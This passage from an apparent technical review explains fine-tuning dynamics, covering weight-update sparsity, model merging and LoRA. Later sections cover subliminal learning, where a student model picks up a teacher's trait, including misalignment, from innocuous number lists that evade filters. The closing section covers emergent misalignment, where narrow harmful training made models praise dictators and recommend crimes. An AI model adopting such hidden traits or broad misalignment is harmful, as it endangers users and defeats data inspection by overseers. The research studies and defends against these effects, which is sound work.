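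Adam moves a weight by at most roughly the learning rate on each step. The *WildTrace* runs used learning rates of 10⁻⁶ for reinforcement learning and 8 × 10⁻⁵ for SFT. For each rate, the table shows how many steps a weight starting exactly on one bfloat16 value would need to reach another if every step moved it by the full learning rate in the same direction.

| Size of the weight | Gap between bfloat16 values | Steps needed at 10⁻⁶ | Steps needed at 8 × 10⁻⁵ |
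|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0000005 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.02 | 0.00012 | about 60 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.0039 | about 2,000 | about 25 |

Training programs usually add updates to a 32-bit copy of the weights, then round that copy to bfloat16 for each calculation. Small updates can therefore accumulate until the rounded value changes. If a program keeps only the bfloat16 weights, an update too small to change the rounded value is lost. Training then needs a larger learning rate to compensate, according to *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026).

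In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) measured weight changes during reinforcement learning in five models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights. About 99 percent of the weights had a nonzero gradient at each step, yet about 99 percent kept the same bfloat16 value from one step to the next. A higher learning rate would make more updates large enough to change that value, but rates above about 5 × 10⁻⁶ made training unstable.

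Updates also accumulate more slowly if they keep changing direction. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Adam?*, compared each new gradient with Adam's running average of earlier ones. The cosine similarity was 0.997 in SFT and −0.007 in reinforcement learning. If a weight near 0.02 moved up or down at random by 10⁻⁶ per step, it would typically need about 3,700 steps to reach a new bfloat16 value, because a random walk's typical distance grows with the square root of the number of steps. This could help explain why 86 percent of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's weights were unchanged, by the older measure, after more than 8,000 steps.

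Shenfeld and colleagues tested whether rounding caused the sparsity by repeating their training with 32-bit numbers. The models performed identically, but the sparsity disappeared. Zhu and colleagues removed most of it by raising the learning rate. Reinforcement learning can therefore work even when it changes most weights.

A model that runs in bfloat16 calculates with rounded weights, so a weight whose rounded value stayed the same contributes nothing to the change in the model's answers. Sometimes very few weights contribute. In *Do We Need Adam?*, Mukherjee and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with Adam (in its AdamW version) and with plain gradient descent. The average scores on six tests were 69.5 and 70.0 respectively, but Adam left 91.3 percent of the weights unchanged and plain gradient descent left 99.99 percent. Plain gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to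 its gradient, so weights with small gradients barely move.

The kind of training data also affects how many weights change. Mukherjee and colleagues found in 2025 that SFT on a model's own correct answers left 91.2 percent of the weights unchanged, while DPO on unfamiliar answers left only about 7 percent unchanged. They conclude that when so few weights change, it is mainly because the training answers are close to what the model would already write. These comparisons include public models whose exact training settings are not always known, so differences in learning rate may explain some of the gap.

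### Why separate runs change the same weights

Zhu and colleagues argue that rounding alone can't explain the pattern, because separate training runs tend to change the same weights. They compared five models that different developers had trained from the same starting model, using different data and reinforcement-learning algorithms. For each pair, they divided the number of weights that changed in both models by the number that changed in at least one. In one layer's matrices, this overlap averaged between 0.55 and 0.60, compared with the 0.37 to 0.47 they estimated for chance. For the query matrix, it was 0.58 against 0.43.

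Suppose two runs each change 60 percent of the weights. If the two sets of changed weights were independent, 36 percent of all weights would change in both runs and 84 percent in at least one, giving an overlap of 36/84, or 0.43. An overlap of 0.58 means that about 44 percent change in both.

This chance estimate assumes that every weight is equally likely to change, but rounding makes small weights much more likely to change than large ones. Suppose half the weights are small and change in 90 percent of runs, while the rest are large and change in 30 percent. Each run still changes 60 percent of the weights on average. If two runs are otherwise independent, 45 percent of the weights change in both and 75 percent change in at least one, so the overlap is 0.60. With these invented numbers, rounding and weight size alone produce as much overlap as the researchers observed.

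The changes also formed stripes, with whole rows or columns of a matrix changing in most runs. Weight size would explain the stripes only if small weights were concentrated in those rows and columns.

### Zhu and colleagues' three-part explanation

Zhu and colleagues propose an explanation with three parts, which they call gates. Reinforcement learning changes the output probabilities only a little at each step, the structure of the pretrained weights steers this small change away from sensitive directions, and rounding then hides the smallest updates.

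They support the claim about small steps with a bound on how far the weights can move. If a step changes the outputs by a KL divergence of at most κ, the length of the weight change is at most about

√(2κ/μ),

where μ is the smallest sensitivity of the outputs, measured by the Fisher matrix F, along any direction in which training moves the weights. If training can move the weights along a direction that hardly affects the outputs, as in the earlier yes/no model, μ is close to zero and the bound allows a very large change. The bound also applies to any sufficiently small SFT step, so it doesn't by itself separate the two methods.

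The claim about steering concerns a matrix's *singular directions*. Consider the matrix

| | |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 |

The matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) turns the vector (1, 1) into (3, 3) and leaves (1, −1) unchanged. Its singular values are therefore 3 and 1, and (1, 1) is its *principal* direction, the one it stretches most. Adding 0.1 to all four entries raises the larger singular value to 3.2 and leaves the other at 1. Adding 0.1 to the two diagonal entries and subtracting 0.1 from the other two raises the smaller value to 1.2 and leaves the larger at 3. Both updates change every weight by 0.1, but only the first changes how strongly the matrix stretches its principal direction.

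Zhu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning barely changed the largest singular values or turned the principal directions, while SFT changed both much more. But a small update can't turn these directions far, whatever the update's own direction. The sine of the angle they turn through is at most the size of the update divided by the gap between neighbouring singular values. In the example, adding 0.1 to the top-left entry and subtracting 0.1 from the bottom-right one turns the principal direction by 2.9 degrees, which is very close to this limit. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) reports average update sizes of about 0.03 for reinforcement learning and 7.4 for SFT. The smaller size of reinforcement learning updates may therefore explain the stability that Zhu and colleagues observed, without any steering.

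Their other evidence concerns individual weights. Measuring the curvature of the loss took too much computation, so they used *principal weights* as a substitute. They rebuilt each matrix from only its main singular directions and picked the positions with the largest entries. Reinforcement learning changed these weights less often than expected by chance, and it changed small weights more often. Rounding alone would produce much the same result, because principal weights tend to be large.

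They also trained a model with 1.5 billion weights while freezing part of it. After 500 steps, training every weight gave an average score of 58.6 on four mathematics tests. Training only the principal half gave 55.4, and training only the other half gave 56.9. This shows more directly that the choice of weights can affect learning. But large weights also need larger updates to affect bfloat16 calculations, so this experiment doesn't separate the effects of steering and rounding either.

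### Rotating the weights without changing the outputs

To test whether the pretrained weights determine where fine-tuning changes them, Zhu and colleagues altered two layers of Qwen3-4B-Base without changing what the model computes. Part of each layer multiplies its input by one matrix, mixes information between tokens, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. They rotated the output of the first matrix and adjusted the second to undo the rotation. In one of the layers, they also reordered the attention heads, the parallel units that do this mixing.

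They then compared where reinforcement learning changed the weights of the original model and the altered one. The overlap fell to about chance level in the altered layers but stayed high in the others. Where the changes occur therefore depends on how the pretrained model's weights are arranged, even when the outputs are the same.

The experiment doesn't show that training avoids sensitive directions, because rotation also changes the sizes of individual weights. Rotating the pair (0.1, 0.001) by 45 degrees gives about (0.070, 0.071), so the pair no longer contains a tiny weight that could change easily despite rounding. Reordering the heads moves their weights to new positions, so the overlap would fall even if each head received the same updates. Comparing only weights of similar size would test the steering claim better.

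### Merging models trained by reinforcement learning

*Model merging* combines separately trained models by averaging their weights or adding up their weight changes. Wu and colleagues found that two models trained with reinforcement learning do not merge easily, though we might expect them to if reinforcement learning changes few weights. The table shows the percentage of problems that models with seven billion weights solved on two mathematics tests, with merging done by simple averaging.

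| Models and test | Before fine-tuning | Average score of the two models | Merged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two reinforcement-learning models, GSM8K | 86.0 | 89.1 | 82.4 |
| Two reinforcement-learning models, MATH | 71.5 | 76.3 | 63.0 |
| Two SFT models, GSM8K | 86.0 | 86.5 | 94.2 |
| Two SFT models, MATH | 71.5 | 58.5 | 71.9 |

Both reinforcement-learning models had improved on MATH, but merging them produced a model worse than the one they started from. If the logits changed linearly with the weights, the merged model's logits would be halfway between those of the two models, and such a large drop would be surprising. The result suggests that a first-order approximation fails even for these small weight changes.

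The contrast with SFT is less clear than it looks in the table. One of the SFT models fell to 45.5 percent on MATH, so merging may mainly have restored an ability that fine-tuning had damaged. Merging two of the smaller SFT models, with 1.5 billion weights each, by averaging lowered the MATH score from an average of 49.0 percent to 45.3 percent. The tests may also partly measure answer format. A coding model in the study scored 57.3 percent on MATH but only 4.8 percent on GSM8K, which is usually the easier test.

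Wu and colleagues say the two models merged poorly because their weight changes were nearly orthogonal, meaning that the dot product of the changes was close to zero. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* also finds that reinforcement learning on different tasks produces nearly orthogonal changes, but gives this as a reason why the tasks interfere less with each other.

We can't settle this disagreement by measuring the angle between two weight changes. In the toy model of joy and sand, changing only *a* is orthogonal to changing only *b*, but both changes affect the answer to the joy prompt. To know whether two changes interfere, we also need to know how the outputs depend on the weights. The angle also depends on the order of training. *GRRR* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning after SFT changes the weights in directions nearly orthogonal to the SFT changes, but that the two methods' changes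 are more aligned when both methods start from the same pretrained model.

Wu and colleagues got better results with a merging method that does use information about outputs. When the two models have changed a weight in opposite directions, the method keeps the change from the model whose outputs are more sensitive to that weight. For the reinforcement-learning models in the table, the merged model scored 70.8 on MATH, compared with 63.5 without the sensitivity step. The higher score was still slightly below the score before fine-tuning.

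### Which answers become more likely

The location of a weight change doesn't tell us which answers it makes more likely. Tomihari studies that question using the one-step formula (the A-K-G decomposition), adapted to reinforcement learning. He splits the kernel into two parts:

K = (φ_o · φ_u) I + W J_o J_uᵀ Wᵀ.

Here φ_o and φ_u are the model's final hidden features for the text we observe and the text it trains on. W is the output layer's weight matrix, and J_o and J_u are the Jacobians of those features with respect to the rest of the weights. The term with the dot product, the *representation part*, is the output layer's share of the kernel, described earlier. The other term, the *gradient part*, describes the effect of changing the features.

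In the models Tomihari measured, the dot products between features from different texts were all positive. The lowest cosine similarity was 0.25 for Pythia-2.8B and 0.04 for Qwen2.5-3B. He proves that when these dot products are positive, the representation part of a rewarded update raises the log-probability of the sampled token more than that of any other token, whatever text the model is given. If a model starts a rewarded answer with "Sure", this part of the update favours "Sure" after unrelated prompts too.

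Tomihari argues that these updates strengthen the model's existing preferences because the model samples likely tokens more often. This doesn't follow if every answer earns the same reward. A token with a probability of 0.1 then gets an upward push of 0.9 one time in ten and a downward push of 0.1 the other nine times, and these cancel on average. The model's preferences sharpen when the reward favours tokens that are already likely, or when several rewarded answers have different probabilities. In the earlier policy-gradient example, one step widened the lead of the more likely of two correct answers, although both had the same reward.

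Tomihari tested the prediction by training Pythia-2.8B with GRPO, using a separate model to score its answers. As training continued, the probabilities for the first token of an answer became more concentrated, and the answers became more alike in meaning and style. The probabilities were more concentrated after one pass of training on only high-reward data than after one pass on only low-reward data.

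Some of the improvement in reward came from this concentration. Tomihari compared the best of several answers from the original model with the best of several from the trained one, and the gap in reward shrank as the number of answers grew. The original model could already write many of the good answers but did so less often. These experiments show that confidence rose and diversity fell, but they don't measure how much of this came from the representation part of the kernel.

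He argues that effective learning also needs the gradient part, because the representation part treats different texts too similarly. Since W appears in the gradient part, he tried training only the output layer first, then the whole model. The first stage barely improved the reward, but the model then improved faster than with ordinary reinforcement learning. The output layer's weights did not grow noticeably and the features changed about as much as usual, so the benefit had a different cause from the one Tomihari and Sato found for a similar two-stage method in supervised training.

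Zhu and colleagues try to explain which stored weights change, while Tomihari tries to explain which tokens become more likely. Neither explanation can be derived from the other. In the rotation experiment, rotating the weights leaves the model's outputs and kernel unchanged, so Tomihari's formula predicts the same effect on the answers, but the visible changes occur in different places. Knowing which weights change isn't enough to predict the effect on the answers either. If we reversed the sign of every reward, the first step would move each weight by the same distance in the opposite direction, which would change mostly the same weights but make the previously favoured answers less likely.

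### LoRA and full fine-tuning

LoRA restricts in advance how the weights can change, so comparing it with full fine-tuning is another way to test whether the form of a change matters. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) finds that the two methods can perform equally well on a task while changing the singular directions of the weight matrices differently. Unlike full fine-tuning, LoRA added what the paper calls *intruder dimensions*, which are new singular directions that the matrix stretches strongly but that resemble none of the original ones.

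A direction that mixes many of a matrix's original singular directions can be unlike any one of them. In a matrix with 2,048 singular directions, an equal mixture of all of them has a cosine similarity of 0.022 with each. A LoRA update concentrates its effect in a few directions, so such a mixture can become one of the directions that the matrix stretches most.

LoRA does not always produce intruder dimensions. LLaMA2-7B had none after LoRA fine-tuning on mathematics with a rank of 2,048, which let the update use 2,048 independent directions, and its weights closely resembled those from full fine-tuning. The paper also reports differences in behaviour between models fine-tuned with the two methods, so equal scores on the training task do not make them equivalent.

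*LoRA Without Regret* (2025), by John Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab, examines when LoRA can match the performance of full fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues report that it found LoRA could do so in reinforcement learning even with a rank of 1. Low-rank training commonly needs a higher learning rate to match full fine-tuning.

Part of Schulman's argument is that a reward provides much less information per answer than SFT, which supplies every token. With a pass-or-fail reward, 100,000 answers provide at most 100,000 bits. Rank-1 adapters on 200 matrices of 2,048 by 2,048 have about 819,000 adjustable numbers, which should be enough to store that many bits. Enough capacity doesn't guarantee that training will find a good solution, but the difference in information suggests why a low rank might limit SFT on a large dataset more than it limits reinforcement learning.

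The rank-1 result also shows that the form of a weight change is a poor guide to performance. Mukherjee and colleagues found in 2025 that updates from full-parameter reinforcement learning left most stored weights unchanged but were nearly full-rank, using over 99 percent of the available independent directions. A rank-1 LoRA update uses only one direction per matrix but can change every entry. If both reach the same score, that score requires neither a sparse update nor a high-rank one.

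Zhu and colleagues suggest a different explanation, that reinforcement learning needs only small changes away from the principal directions, and a low-rank adapter can approximate these changes. They also dispute a suggestion in *LoRA Without Regret* that variants such as PiSSA should work even better. PiSSA starts its adapters from the principal directions of the pretrained matrices, which they believe reinforcement learning should avoid.

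One set of reinforcement learning experiments compared ordinary LoRA with PiSSA on a 1.5-billion-weight model, using ranks of 8, 32 and 64 and three learning rates. The comparison was repeated at rank 64 on a three-billion-weight Llama model. PiSSA gave no clear improvement, and at the higher learning rates it often collapsed early while LoRA remained more stable. The runs lasted only 200 steps. They are good evidence against assuming that PiSSA's advantages in supervised fine-tuning carry over to reinforcement learning, but they do not show that movement along principal directions caused the collapses. PiSSA also starts with larger adapter weights than LoRA, so the same learning rate can have a different effect on the model's outputs.

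## How unrelated training data can pass on a trait

In *subliminal learning*, a model acquires a trait from training data that have no visible connection to that trait. Cloud, Le and colleagues described the effect in 2025 and published a later version of their study in *Nature* in 2026. They told one model, the teacher, to love a certain animal and had it write lists of numbers. They then trained a second model, the student, on those lists, and it named that animal as its favourite more often than before. The effect appeared mainly when teacher and student started from the same model. Misaligned behaviour can pass from teacher to student in the same way.

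Training a model on numbers can change its answers about animals, even though the two have little meaning in common, because the kernel depends on shared weights.

### The number experiments

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) followed the usual procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They gave the teacher a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) that began "You love cats." They then asked it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers and discarded every answer that contained anything else, until they had 10,000 valid ones. The student was the same model without the system prompt. After ordinary SFT on the numbers, the student answered 50 differently worded questions about its favourite animal, 100 times each.

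Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) filtered more strictly in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, using another language model to look for hidden references to cats, such as the number 9 (for nine lives) or character codes that spell "cat".

The main control is a student trained on numbers from a teacher with no favourite animal. Li, Ying and colleagues ran this comparison on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026), with 2,000 answers per model. The original model chose cats 3.1 percent of the time and the control student 2.9 percent. The student whose teacher favoured cats chose them 91.1 percent of the time.

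Results vary a lot between studies. With the same model and animal, Nief and colleagues got 39 percent when they used Qwen's default system prompt in both training and testing and chose the best LoRA rank. They saw almost no effect in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. But in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) found that students based on that model chose the teacher's animal almost every time. Hadley and Gultepe used three times as many examples and different training settings.

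The student may pick up the topic of its teacher's preference more than the preference itself. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, also trained students on numbers from teachers told to hate cats. When asked which animal they loved, these students named a cat in 39 percent of answers, compared with 42 percent for students of cat-loving teachers and 8 percent for the original model. However, students of owl-hating teachers never named the owl as their favourite.

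### Why a shared starting point matters

Suppose teacher and student both start with weights θ₀, and training then moves the teacher by Δθ_T. The student trains to match the teacher's outputs on some input, where the Jacobian is J. If the teacher's move is small, its outputs differ from the student's by about JΔθ_T. With half the squared difference as the loss, one step of gradient descent moves the student by

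Δθ_S = ηJᵀJΔθ_T.

The dot product of the two moves is

Δθ_T · Δθ_S = ηΔθ_TᵀJᵀJΔθ_T = η‖JΔθ_T‖².

A squared length is never negative, so the student's step never points away from the teacher's move, whatever the input. Their dot product is zero only if the teacher's move has no first-order effect on the outputs being matched. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (Zhang and Chen, 2026), which also covers ordinary networks, presents this as the core of a theorem by Cloud and colleagues.

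If the teacher took a single gradient step on some loss, Δθ_T points in the direction that lowers that loss fastest. To first order, the student's step then also lowers the loss or leaves it unchanged, even though the student is never trained on the teacher's training data.

This happens in the toy model of joy and sand. Training the teacher on the joy prompt raised *a* and *b* by 0.88 each. We then train a student with the original weights to match only the teacher's sand logit, which depends only on *a* and is 0.88 higher than the student's. With η = 0.5, one step raises *a* by 0.44. This also raises the student's joy logit by 0.44, although the student never trained on joy.

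Language-model students usually train on sampled text instead of the teacher's logits. Averaged over many samples, the Fisher matrix F replaces JᵀJ, and the dot product becomes ηΔθ_TᵀFΔθ_T. For small weight changes, this is about 2η times the KL divergence between the original model's answers and the teacher's. The student can therefore move toward the teacher if the teacher's numbers differ statistically from the original model's, even if no single list looks unusual. A filter can remove lists that mention cats, but small differences in how often each number appears will mostly remain.

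### What the proof leaves open

The student can fail to acquire the trait even when its weight change has a positive dot product with the teacher's. Suppose the teacher's two weights rise by 2 and 1, and the trait's logit is the first weight minus the second. The teacher's trait logit rises by 1. If the output the student is trained to match depends only on the second weight, the student raises only that weight, and its trait logit falls, although the dot product of the two weight changes is positive. This can't happen when the teacher has taken one gradient step to raise the trait's logit, but it can after many steps on varied data.

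Zhang and Chen measure how much of the trait the matched outputs reveal. They estimate the part of Δθ_T that someone could reconstruct from those outputs, then calculate what share of the trait's change this part would produce. The share is 0.5 for joy and sand, and −1 in the example above.

They tested this measure on networks that classify both digits and clothing. They trained the teacher to confuse trousers with sandals, then trained the student only to match the teacher's digit outputs on pictures of digits. In a narrow fully connected network, the share was about 0.11, and the student confused the clothes about 0.41 times as often as the teacher did. In two small convolutional networks, both figures were close to zero, so a shared starting point is not enough by itself to pass on the trait.

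The proof also assumes that the teacher's weights have moved only a short way. In another experiment, Zhang and Chen raised the teacher's learning rate so that its weights moved further. The student's accuracy first rose, because the teacher had more to pass on, and then fell. They attribute the fall to changes in J, which make the first-order approximation unreliable.

If the student starts from different weights than the teacher, the gap between their outputs reflects every difference between the two models, not just the teacher's training. The student's first step then need not follow Δθ_T. Even when both start from the same weights, the proof covers only that first step.

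### Matching outputs that nobody uses

Cloud and colleagues also produced the effect in a small digit classifier, where it is easier to analyse. The network has ten outputs for the digits and a few extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher trains on labelled digits using only the first ten, but its extra outputs change too, because all the outputs share the earlier layers. The student starts from the same initial weights as the teacher and trains only to match the extra outputs on images of random noise, yet it learns to recognise digits.

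In September 2026 Li and colleagues varied which weights the student could change.

| Student | Accuracy on digits (%) |
|---|---|
| Same start as the teacher, all weights trained | 75.2 |
| Same start, only the shared layers trained | 73.1 |
| Same start, only the extra outputs' own weights trained | 8.4 |
| Different start | 9.5 |
| No training to match the teacher | 8.4 |

They explain the transfer with a *cross-task kernel*, which measures how strongly training on the extra outputs moves the digit outputs. Let W_z be the final weight matrix for the digits and W_h the one for the extra outputs. Neither matrix affects the other's outputs, so any influence has to pass through the shared layers. For a digit picture x_o and a noise image x_u, the cross-task kernel is

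M = W_z K_g(x_o, x_u) W_hᵀ,

where K_g is the kernel of the features that the shared layers produce.

Suppose the teacher takes one step of size η_T on the digit picture, where the error on its digit logits is G. This changes its extra outputs on the noise image by −η_T MᵀG. When the student takes a step of size η to match them, its digit logits change by

−ηη_T MMᵀG.

Direct training on the picture would change the student's outputs on it by −ηKG, so MMᵀ acts as a substitute for the ordinary kernel K. Since GᵀMMᵀG = ‖MᵀG‖² is never negative, the student's loss on the picture doesn't rise, to first order. This is the shared-start proof written in terms of outputs.

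M has one column for each extra output, so with a single extra output, a noise image can move the ten digit logits along only one direction. In the experiments, accuracy rose steeply with the number of extra outputs and levelled off between five and ten. The limit on each image is only part of the reason a few outputs work poorly, because different images can move the logits in different directions.

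Noise images also worked better than real digits, which worked better than images of a single constant value. Li and colleagues argue that noise activates many more directions in the shared layers than structured images do. They also suggest that structured images can make the kernel almost vanish. The first explanation seems better, because a nearly vanishing kernel is hard to believe for real digits when Ren and Sutherland found that training on one digit clearly affects similar ones.

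A similar pattern appeared in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Students chose cats 90.8 percent of the time after training on the teacher's numbers, 63.1 percent after training on its responses to random gibberish, and 34.3 percent after training on its answers to medical questions. These results are weaker evidence about kernels, because medical questions restrict what the teacher can write, so its answers may contain less trace of the system prompt.

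### Whether the alignment lasts

In April 2026, Kitkana and Arora tested whether the student keeps moving in a helpful direction after its first step (*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, 2026). They used 100 random seeds to train digit classifiers with three extra outputs. The students' average accuracy was 55.3 percent, and individual runs ranged from 26 to 76 percent.

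During training, the researchers compared the gradient of the matching loss with the gradient of the digit loss at the student's current weights. The dot product was positive on 78 percent of steps, but the average cosine similarity was only 0.0075. For comparison, two random directions in a network of this size, about 270,000 weights, typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.002, positive or negative. The digit loss fell fastest early in training, when the two gradients were most aligned.

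They then removed the part of each matching gradient that pointed along the digit gradient, whenever the dot product was positive. Accuracy fell to 10.1 percent, about the level of guessing, while the student matched the extra outputs as well as before. The slight alignment therefore seems to cause the learning. But they left the gradients with negative dot products unchanged, which biased training against learning the digits. Removing the component whatever the sign of the dot product would have been a fairer test.

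They also tried *liminal training*, which penalises changes in the student's extra outputs early in training, then relaxes the penalty. It reduced the alignment during the first pass through the data, but final accuracy was still 49.0 percent. Li and colleagues suggest that a weak alignment can be enough because the helpful part of each update accumulates over many steps. They assume that the rest, which is interference from other examples and changing Jacobians, averages out.

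### Competing explanations for language models

In the number experiments, the teacher's trait usually comes from a system prompt, which changes no weights, so Δθ_T is zero. The shared-start proof therefore doesn't apply to these cases as it stands.

Blank and colleagues propose that the student learns a *steering vector*, a fixed list of numbers that pushes a model towards a trait when added to the model's internal activations. They measured how, on average, the system prompt changed the teacher's activations and fine-tuning changed the student's. The two changes became more similar in direction as training went on. For a student trained on ordinary numbers, their cosine similarity stayed at about 0.1.

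Removing the vector from the teacher's activations while the teacher wrote its numbers prevented nearly all the transfer, even with the system prompt in place. Undoing the student's change along the student's own vector removed more than half of the trait. If the system prompt acts like a fixed vector, we can treat the teacher as a copy of the original model with slightly different bias weights, so the shared-start argument is relevant again.

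The steering account also helps predict which traits transfer. Blank and colleagues tested preferences for 16 animals in Qwen and found that the better a vector could induce a preference directly, the better that preference tended to transfer through numbers (a correlation of 0.75). Preferences did not transfer for four animals whose vectors had no effect, including raccoons and frogs.

Hadley and Gultepe instead compare the teacher to a random network. They propose that the cat prompt changes the number probabilities through accidental connections in the weights, and that training on the numbers can turn this change back into a preference for cats only if the student has the same connections. If so, adding more accidental connections should strengthen the effect. To test this, they added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy copy as both teacher and student. Preferences shifted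 1.9 times as much as without the noise in Gemma 2B, and 1.3 times as much in Llama-3.1-8B. They acknowledge that they ran only one version of this test and that it doesn't show that accidental connections cause the effect in the unmodified models.

Both accounts explain why the teacher and student have to share a starting point. Blank and colleagues also think the numbers carry side effects of the vector that are specific to one model. In their tests, steering a model towards a trait made it more likely to produce its own trait-related numbers, but steering OLMo this way made it less likely to produce Qwen's.

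The disagreement is about what a student learns from a prompted teacher. Hadley and Gultepe found that students imitated a steering vector only when the researchers had applied one to the teacher. The results may conflict partly because Hadley and Gultepe built their vectors from requests such as "Tell me about" followed by an animal's name, whereas Blank and colleagues used the teacher's actual system prompt. But Hadley and Gultepe also trained a vector at one layer directly on the prompted teachers' numbers, and it did not reliably produce the preference. This is stronger evidence against the steering account, at least for the two models they used.

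Amjith and colleagues found opposing evidence using prompted teachers and Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that handles both text and images. After training on numbers alone, the students represented unrelated pictures as slightly more like their trait. Adding a student's average change to every token of the original model produced a shift in the same direction, about twice as large.

The steering account also has to explain why the effect depends so much on the surrounding text. Nief and colleagues trained a student with Qwen's default system prompt, which names the model. The student chose cats 39 percent of the time when tested with the same prompt, but only 2.6 percent with an empty one. Applying the LoRA changes only at the word "Qwen" restored most of the effect. If the student added the same vector everywhere, the effect would not depend on that word. Perhaps fine-tuning teaches the student a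 direction but ties it to tokens that appear in both training and testing.

### LoRA, Adam and full fine-tuning

Two studies from June 2026 found no subliminal learning with full fine-tuning, which trains all of a language model's weights, but a study from November 2026 did find an effect. The June studies reach different conclusions about plain gradient descent.

| Study | Full fine-tuning | LoRA with plain gradient descent |
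|---|---|---|
| Blank and colleagues | No effect in three models | No effect |
| Nief and colleagues | No effect in Qwen2.5-7B | About as strong as with AdamW |
| Amjith and colleagues | More cat images with Qwen3-VL-8B | – |

Blank and colleagues say that plain gradient descent fails because a small fraction of the LoRA weights have very large gradients, which outweigh the weak signal along the steering vector. Adam reduces the updates to those weights. When they froze the tenth of the weights with the largest gradients and gave the others a common scale, the effect appeared without Adam. They could not reproduce Nief and colleagues' positive result with plain gradient descent, so we can't yet say whether the effect needs Adam.

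Nief and colleagues call the effect an artefact of LoRA, partly because it depends on rank. With the default system prompt in both training and testing, the cat preference peaked at 39 percent at rank 8 and fell to about 1 percent at rank 256. The eagle preference was 23 percent at rank 8, 72 percent at rank 128 and 6.5 percent at rank 512. Nief and colleagues suggest that a student with the right rank fits the numbers in its training data by learning the preference, while a higher rank gives it enough freedom to fit them in some other way.

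Amjith and colleagues fully fine-tuned two students on numbers generated by a teacher that preferred cats, then used each student to interpret prompts for an image generator. With the prompt "My favorite animal", the share of cat pictures rose by 21.4 percentage points over the original model, compared with 9.9 points for students trained with LoRA. Both confidence intervals exclude zero. The trait can therefore pass to a student without LoRA, although this result covers one trait in one model and was measured in pictures instead of text answers.

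The amount of data may explain part of the difference. Both June studies trained on 10,000 examples, while Amjith and colleagues used 100,000. In their LoRA students, the shift in picture representations was nearly seven times as large with 100,000 examples as with 10,000. How researchers measure the trait may matter too. As the LoRA rank rose from 8 to 256, the students' average gain over the original model in the log-probability of naming their trait fell only from 3.87 to 3.42. A count of sampled answers can miss such a gain if another answer remains more likely. Subliminal learning had also already occurred in the digit classifiers, where all the weights were trainable.

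### Why reading the data is not enough

The same file of numbers can give one student model a love of cats and leave a student based on a different model unchanged. A test that looks only at the file gives the same result for both students, so it can't tell us what a particular student will learn. A statistician could show that the cat-loving teacher's numbers differ from ordinary ones, but not that training on them would give a particular model a love of cats. Cloud and colleagues asked language models to judge the data, and also placed many examples in a model's prompt. According to Hadley and Gultepe, neither method identified the trait.

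Including the shared weights in the analysis supplies the missing information. The gradient of the loss on the numbers, computed at the student's starting weights, gives the direction of the student's first training step. We can then check whether that step would make the student more likely to name "cat" as its favourite animal, much as TracIn compares a training example with a query. But the signal may be very weak, as in the digit experiments, and we have to know which question to ask.

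Hadley and Gultepe tried a version of this check on the original model. When they had steered the teacher with an animal's vector, the average gradient on its numbers tended to point along that vector, clearly in Gemma and less clearly in Llama. They learned nothing useful from the gradients for prompted teachers. Blank and colleagues, however, found a small component along a prompted teacher's vector by comparing gradients on its numbers with gradients on ordinary numbers. Both groups already knew which direction to look for.

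After training, the change in the student's weights can be easier to interpret. Amjith and colleagues developed a *weight lens*, which finds the direction that represents each word in the original model, then measures how strongly the student's LoRA changes write along that direction. They used it to rank 12,688 English words for each of 30 students with animal or colour traits. The word for the student's trait ranked first for 24 students and in the top ten for all 30. Most of the other six were trained to have a cat trait, and their top word was "kitten".

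The lens worked less well when the teacher had hated the animal or colour. The trait's name did not appear in the top ten for any of the 19 students, and words such as "coward" and "stressful" ranked higher. When the researchers added phrases such as "hate owl" to a shorter list of candidates, the correct phrase came first for 11 of the 19.

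## Why narrow training can change behaviour broadly

In *emergent misalignment*, fine-tuning a model on harmful examples from one subject makes it give harmful answers on a surprisingly wide range of other subjects. Anyone who reads these examples can see what is wrong with them, which is not true of the number lists in subliminal learning.

Betley and colleagues described the effect in 2025, after fine-tuning a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code. Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the model began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked about topics unrelated to code. It gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time on eight questions the researchers selected, and 6 percent of the time on a set of 48 they fixed in advance. Most of the broad misalignment disappeared when they presented the same vulnerable code as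 material for a security course, so the code's apparent purpose also mattered.

The one-step formula leads us to expect that training on one subject will have some effect on answers about others, because different prompts share weights. But a large model has enough weights to learn insecure coding without changing its other answers. The training data contain nothing about other subjects, so they fit a narrow change and a general one equally well, and we need another explanation for why training produces the general one.

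### Forcing a model to learn only the narrow task

*Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, a research update that preceded the 2026 conference paper by Soligo, Turner and colleagues, describes how they produced a narrowly misaligned model to compare with a broadly misaligned one. The training task was giving bad medical advice, with 6,000 examples.

They first tried mixing in good advice on other subjects. The model still became broadly misaligned when only a sixth of the data was bad medical advice, and with much less than that it hardly learned to give bad medical advice at all. They then added a penalty to the loss:

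loss on bad medical advice + λ × KL on other subjects.

The KL term compares the fine-tuned model's output probabilities with those of the original chat model. GPT-4o generated the texts for this comparison by turning each medical question, with its good and bad answers, into a parallel example on another subject, such as finance.

| Training | Bad advice on medical questions (%) | Misaligned answers to general questions (%) |
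|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice only | about 60 | about 40 |
| Diluted 1:12 with good advice on other subjects | under 5 | 0 |
| Bad medical advice with the KL penalty | up to 65 | 0 |

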